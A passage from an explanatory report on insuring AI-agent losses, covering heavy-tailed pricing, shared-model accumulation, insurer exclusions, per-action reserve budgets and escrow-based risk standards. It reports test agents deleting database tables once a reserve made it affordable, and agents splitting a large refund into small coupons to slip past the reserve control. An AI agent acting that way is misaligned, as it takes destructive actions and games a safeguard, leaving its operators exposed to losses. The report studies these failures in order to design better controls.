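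Multiplying the first three factors for class B gives an expected loss of $600,000 a year. With a 20% margin and the other factors set to 1, the premium would be $750,000. The formula has no separate term for capital, but insurance regulators typically require enough to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, which is about $5.6 million for class B. If capital costs 10% a year, holding that much adds about $560,000 a year, almost as much as the expected loss. An insurer with 100 similar but independent clients would need about half as much capital for each. At a tail index of 0.8, the mean loss is infinite, so adding clients would increase the capital needed for each one.

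### Accumulation

Insurers can usually cope with large individual losses if the losses are independent. If 1,000 clients each have an independent 1% chance a year of losing $10 million, their insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and would pay over $200 million less than once in 500 years. If one fault with the same 1% annual probability causes all the losses instead, the expected payment is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs. Adding clients does not average out a shared fault, and neither does adding agents to a fleet that shares a model.

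The most obvious shared cause of losses is the model, since three companies supply the models for most deployments. Other shared causes include cloud providers, widely used agent software, attacks that spread from one agent to another, and a court ruling that makes many companies liable at once. Agents from different companies could also set off chains of errors in each other. Trout and colleagues have found no catastrophic loss from any of these so far.

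Many developers reportedly keep a second provider's model as a backup. That helps when a model goes offline, but much less when it keeps working and makes wrong payments that nobody notices.

### Exclusions, limits and public backstops

Insurers have responded mainly by refusing the risk or capping it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings. The standard definition covers any system that learns from data and can create content, so it does not distinguish a program that drafts slogans from an agent that moves money.

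A few specialist insurers sell cover that explicitly includes AI. Some add it to a cyber policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses. Others sell separate policies for false outputs, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to reputation. As of July 2026, the highest limits were about $50 million, which Trout and colleagues estimate is a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest users will need.

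One recommendation for controlling accumulation is that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. This protects the insurer but can leave a client without cover for the most likely shared cause of loss. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because without detailed logs it may be impossible to tell whether a wrong payment came from the model or from the client's own settings. Insurers must also define what counts as one event. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

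These restrictions are consistent with a heavy tail, but they don't show that insurers have measured one. An insurer that knew nothing about the tail would also set low limits and exclude losses from shared causes.

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could provide almost no cover for losses above about $50 billion, such as those from the collapse of critical infrastructure, so they call for government backstops. Their model is the US scheme for nuclear accidents, in which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The argument about capacity is sound, although the insurance industry would benefit from such a backstop. Public money could also weaken the incentive to prevent losses, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this happened with US terrorism insurance, which they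 describe as a straight subsidy.

### Paying for each action from a reserve

An organisation can also price actions internally. In the reserve scheme of *Insuring Every Action*, each agent or task has a budget of reserve capital, and a risky action can go ahead only if the budget covers its possible loss.

The software first sorts every proposed action into one of seven classes, using facts such as whether the action moves money or binds an outsider. Each class has a safe default that applies if the agent can't afford the action.

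| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | view an order | do it |
| Additive write | add a row | do it |
| Small payment | issue a coupon | do it |
| Modifying write | change an address | show the change without making it |
| Destructive | delete a table | record the request |
| Large payment | issue a large refund | draft it for human approval |
| External commitment | email a customer | pass it to a person |

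The first three classes cost nothing. For the others, the scheme works as follows:

1. It estimates how much more the action could lose than its safe default, and adds a safety margin. The result is the price.
2. If the price fits within the remaining reserve, the software deducts it and issues a single-use permit. If not, the safe default applies.
3. Before executing the action, the software checks that nothing relevant has changed since it set the price. If something has, it must price the action again or use the safe default.

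The agent never holds the credentials to act without a permit. The reserve also doesn't refill when an action turns out to be harmless.

If each action's price is likely enough to cover its loss, total losses will stay within the total reserve with, for example, 95% probability. The proof adds up the chances that each price is too low, so unlike methods that assume independence, it holds even if the losses share a cause, provided each price already allows for that cause.

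The guarantee becomes expensive over many actions. To cover a year of 10,000 class B actions with 95% confidence, each action's price would have to cover its loss 99.9995% of the time. At a tail index of 1.2, that price is about $830,000 per action, or $8.3 billion for the year. If the losses are independent, a single fund of about $1.1 million would cover the year's total with the same confidence. At a tail index of 0.8, the price per action would be about $7.5 million. The scheme therefore suits short tasks with a few risky steps better than a whole fleet, and it needs the same tail estimates that banks could not make reliably.

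*Insuring Every Action* tests the scheme in four environments and measures the reserve needed to release 50%, 75% and 90% of the agent's authority. Authority here is a weighted share of the priced actions the agent proposes.

| Environment | 50% of authority | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer refunds | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Recorded retail service tasks | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Recorded airline service tasks | 1,014 | 2,150 | not reached |
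| Database changes | 6,457 | not reached | not reached |

The reserve needed to release half the authority varies 22-fold, and it is highest where an agent can delete whole tables. (The text is inconsistent about the database figure, which it elsewhere places above 8,000, the largest budget tested. But the agent did reach 55% of its authority within that budget, which supports the lower figure.)

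The refund losses behind these reserves came from a simulator, the database losses from an assumed cost for each mistake, and the retail and airline figures from stand-ins based on the reserves themselves. None came from an insurance claim. If the assumed cost of deleting a table were ten times higher, the database would need a much larger reserve and the spread would widen. The experiments therefore show that the software can apply one set of rules to very different tasks, but not that the reserves would cover real losses or that real businesses would differ by a factor of 22.

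The database results also show a weakness in using a reserve as a control, since the reserve might pay for damage without preventing it. With a budget of 6,250, no agent deleted a table and the average loss was $227. Raising the budget by 4%, to 6,500, made deletion affordable. Agents then deleted a table in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose to $947, about the same as with no control.

Agents could also cause the same loss through actions that required a smaller reserve. Under an early version of the rules, a $500 refund required a reserve of 675, while ten $50 coupons required none. A revised version prices such a group of actions as a whole before allowing any of them.

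### Escrow, collateral and cover for single jobs

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which deals with who pays when an agent working for someone else fails. The standard borrows from online marketplaces, which hold a buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive; from financial exchanges, which require traders to put down a deposit called margin; and from construction, where a performance bond pays the client if the builder doesn't finish.

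Under the standard, the agent's fee stays in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. If the job also requires the customer's own money, an underwriter can insure that money for a premium and require the agent's provider to post collateral. In one example, a customer wants $10 changed into Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges $0.20 and asks for $1 of collateral. If a covered failure occurs, the provider can lose the collateral, and the underwriter repays the customer's loss up to an agreed limit. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the customer can go ahead without insurance.

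Compared with the reserve scheme, this arrangement puts some of the agent provider's money at risk and has an outsider set the price. But it adds no protection above the limit, and it suits a currency exchange much better than a deleted database, where the customer's possible loss is hard to bound.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 independent jobs in which agents failed 15% of the time on average. An underwriter who knew every risk exactly and charged only the expected loss ended with a deficit of 1,412. This was only one random run, and a deficit is unsurprising because that price leaves no margin for bad luck. Charging 10% more produced a surplus, but doubling the price cut the share of customers who bought cover from 45% to 13%.

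When the underwriter missed every sign of risk, the share of customers who bought cover rose to 82%, and the underwriter ended with a deficit of 67,483. High demand for cover can therefore be a sign that the price is too low. The simulation used invented failure rates and assumed that failures had no shared causes, so a real underwriter would face a harder problem. Hua and colleagues identify estimating the risk as the bottleneck.

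The standard is also at an early stage. Co-author Chandler Fang, whose startup T54 Labs publishes the standard, describes the paper as a first step, with detailed risk models for different uses still to come (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*).

### Whether a price can guide oversight

An organisation can estimate what a control is worth from how much its insurer lowers the premium when the control is in place. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security, and a 25% discount on a $750,000 premium would save $187,500. If a $20,000 round of class B review earned that discount, the organisation would have good reason to pay for it even if it had recorded no losses itself.

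Some evidence suggests that such discounts help. US malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims to find safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients to one in 100,000, although other medical advances probably contributed.

For agents, a lack of data is the easiest obstacle to fix. If 100 organisations like the one in the running example shared their records, they would have 1,000 class B losses a year. The 95% range for the tail index would narrow to about 1.13 to 1.27, and the estimate of the 1-in-1,000-year loss would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 100. The organisations would have to be similar and their losses independent. Sharing data can help even when sharing losses doesn't. But public databases rarely record what an incident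 cost, and insurers tend to keep their figures secret. Major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021.

Failures with a shared cause are harder to price, and an exclusion removes them from the premium. If a policy doesn't cover failures of the underlying model, the insurer has no reason to reward a client for being able to halt every agent when the model goes wrong. The client has to work out the value of that control itself.

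Likewise, the premium doesn't reflect losses above the policy limit. If a policy pays at most $1 million per loss, a hard limit that reduces a possible loss from $20 million to $1 million saves the insurer nothing, so it earns no discount, although it may save the organisation from ruin. With a tail index of 1.2, even a $50 million policy limit leaves about 15% of the expected class B loss uninsured. With a tail index of 0.8 and a maximum possible loss of $1 billion, it leaves about half uninsured. An organisation can therefore use a premium to help decide how much to spend on reducing losses within the policy limit, but it should base its hard limits on the losses that it and the people its agents could harm can bear.
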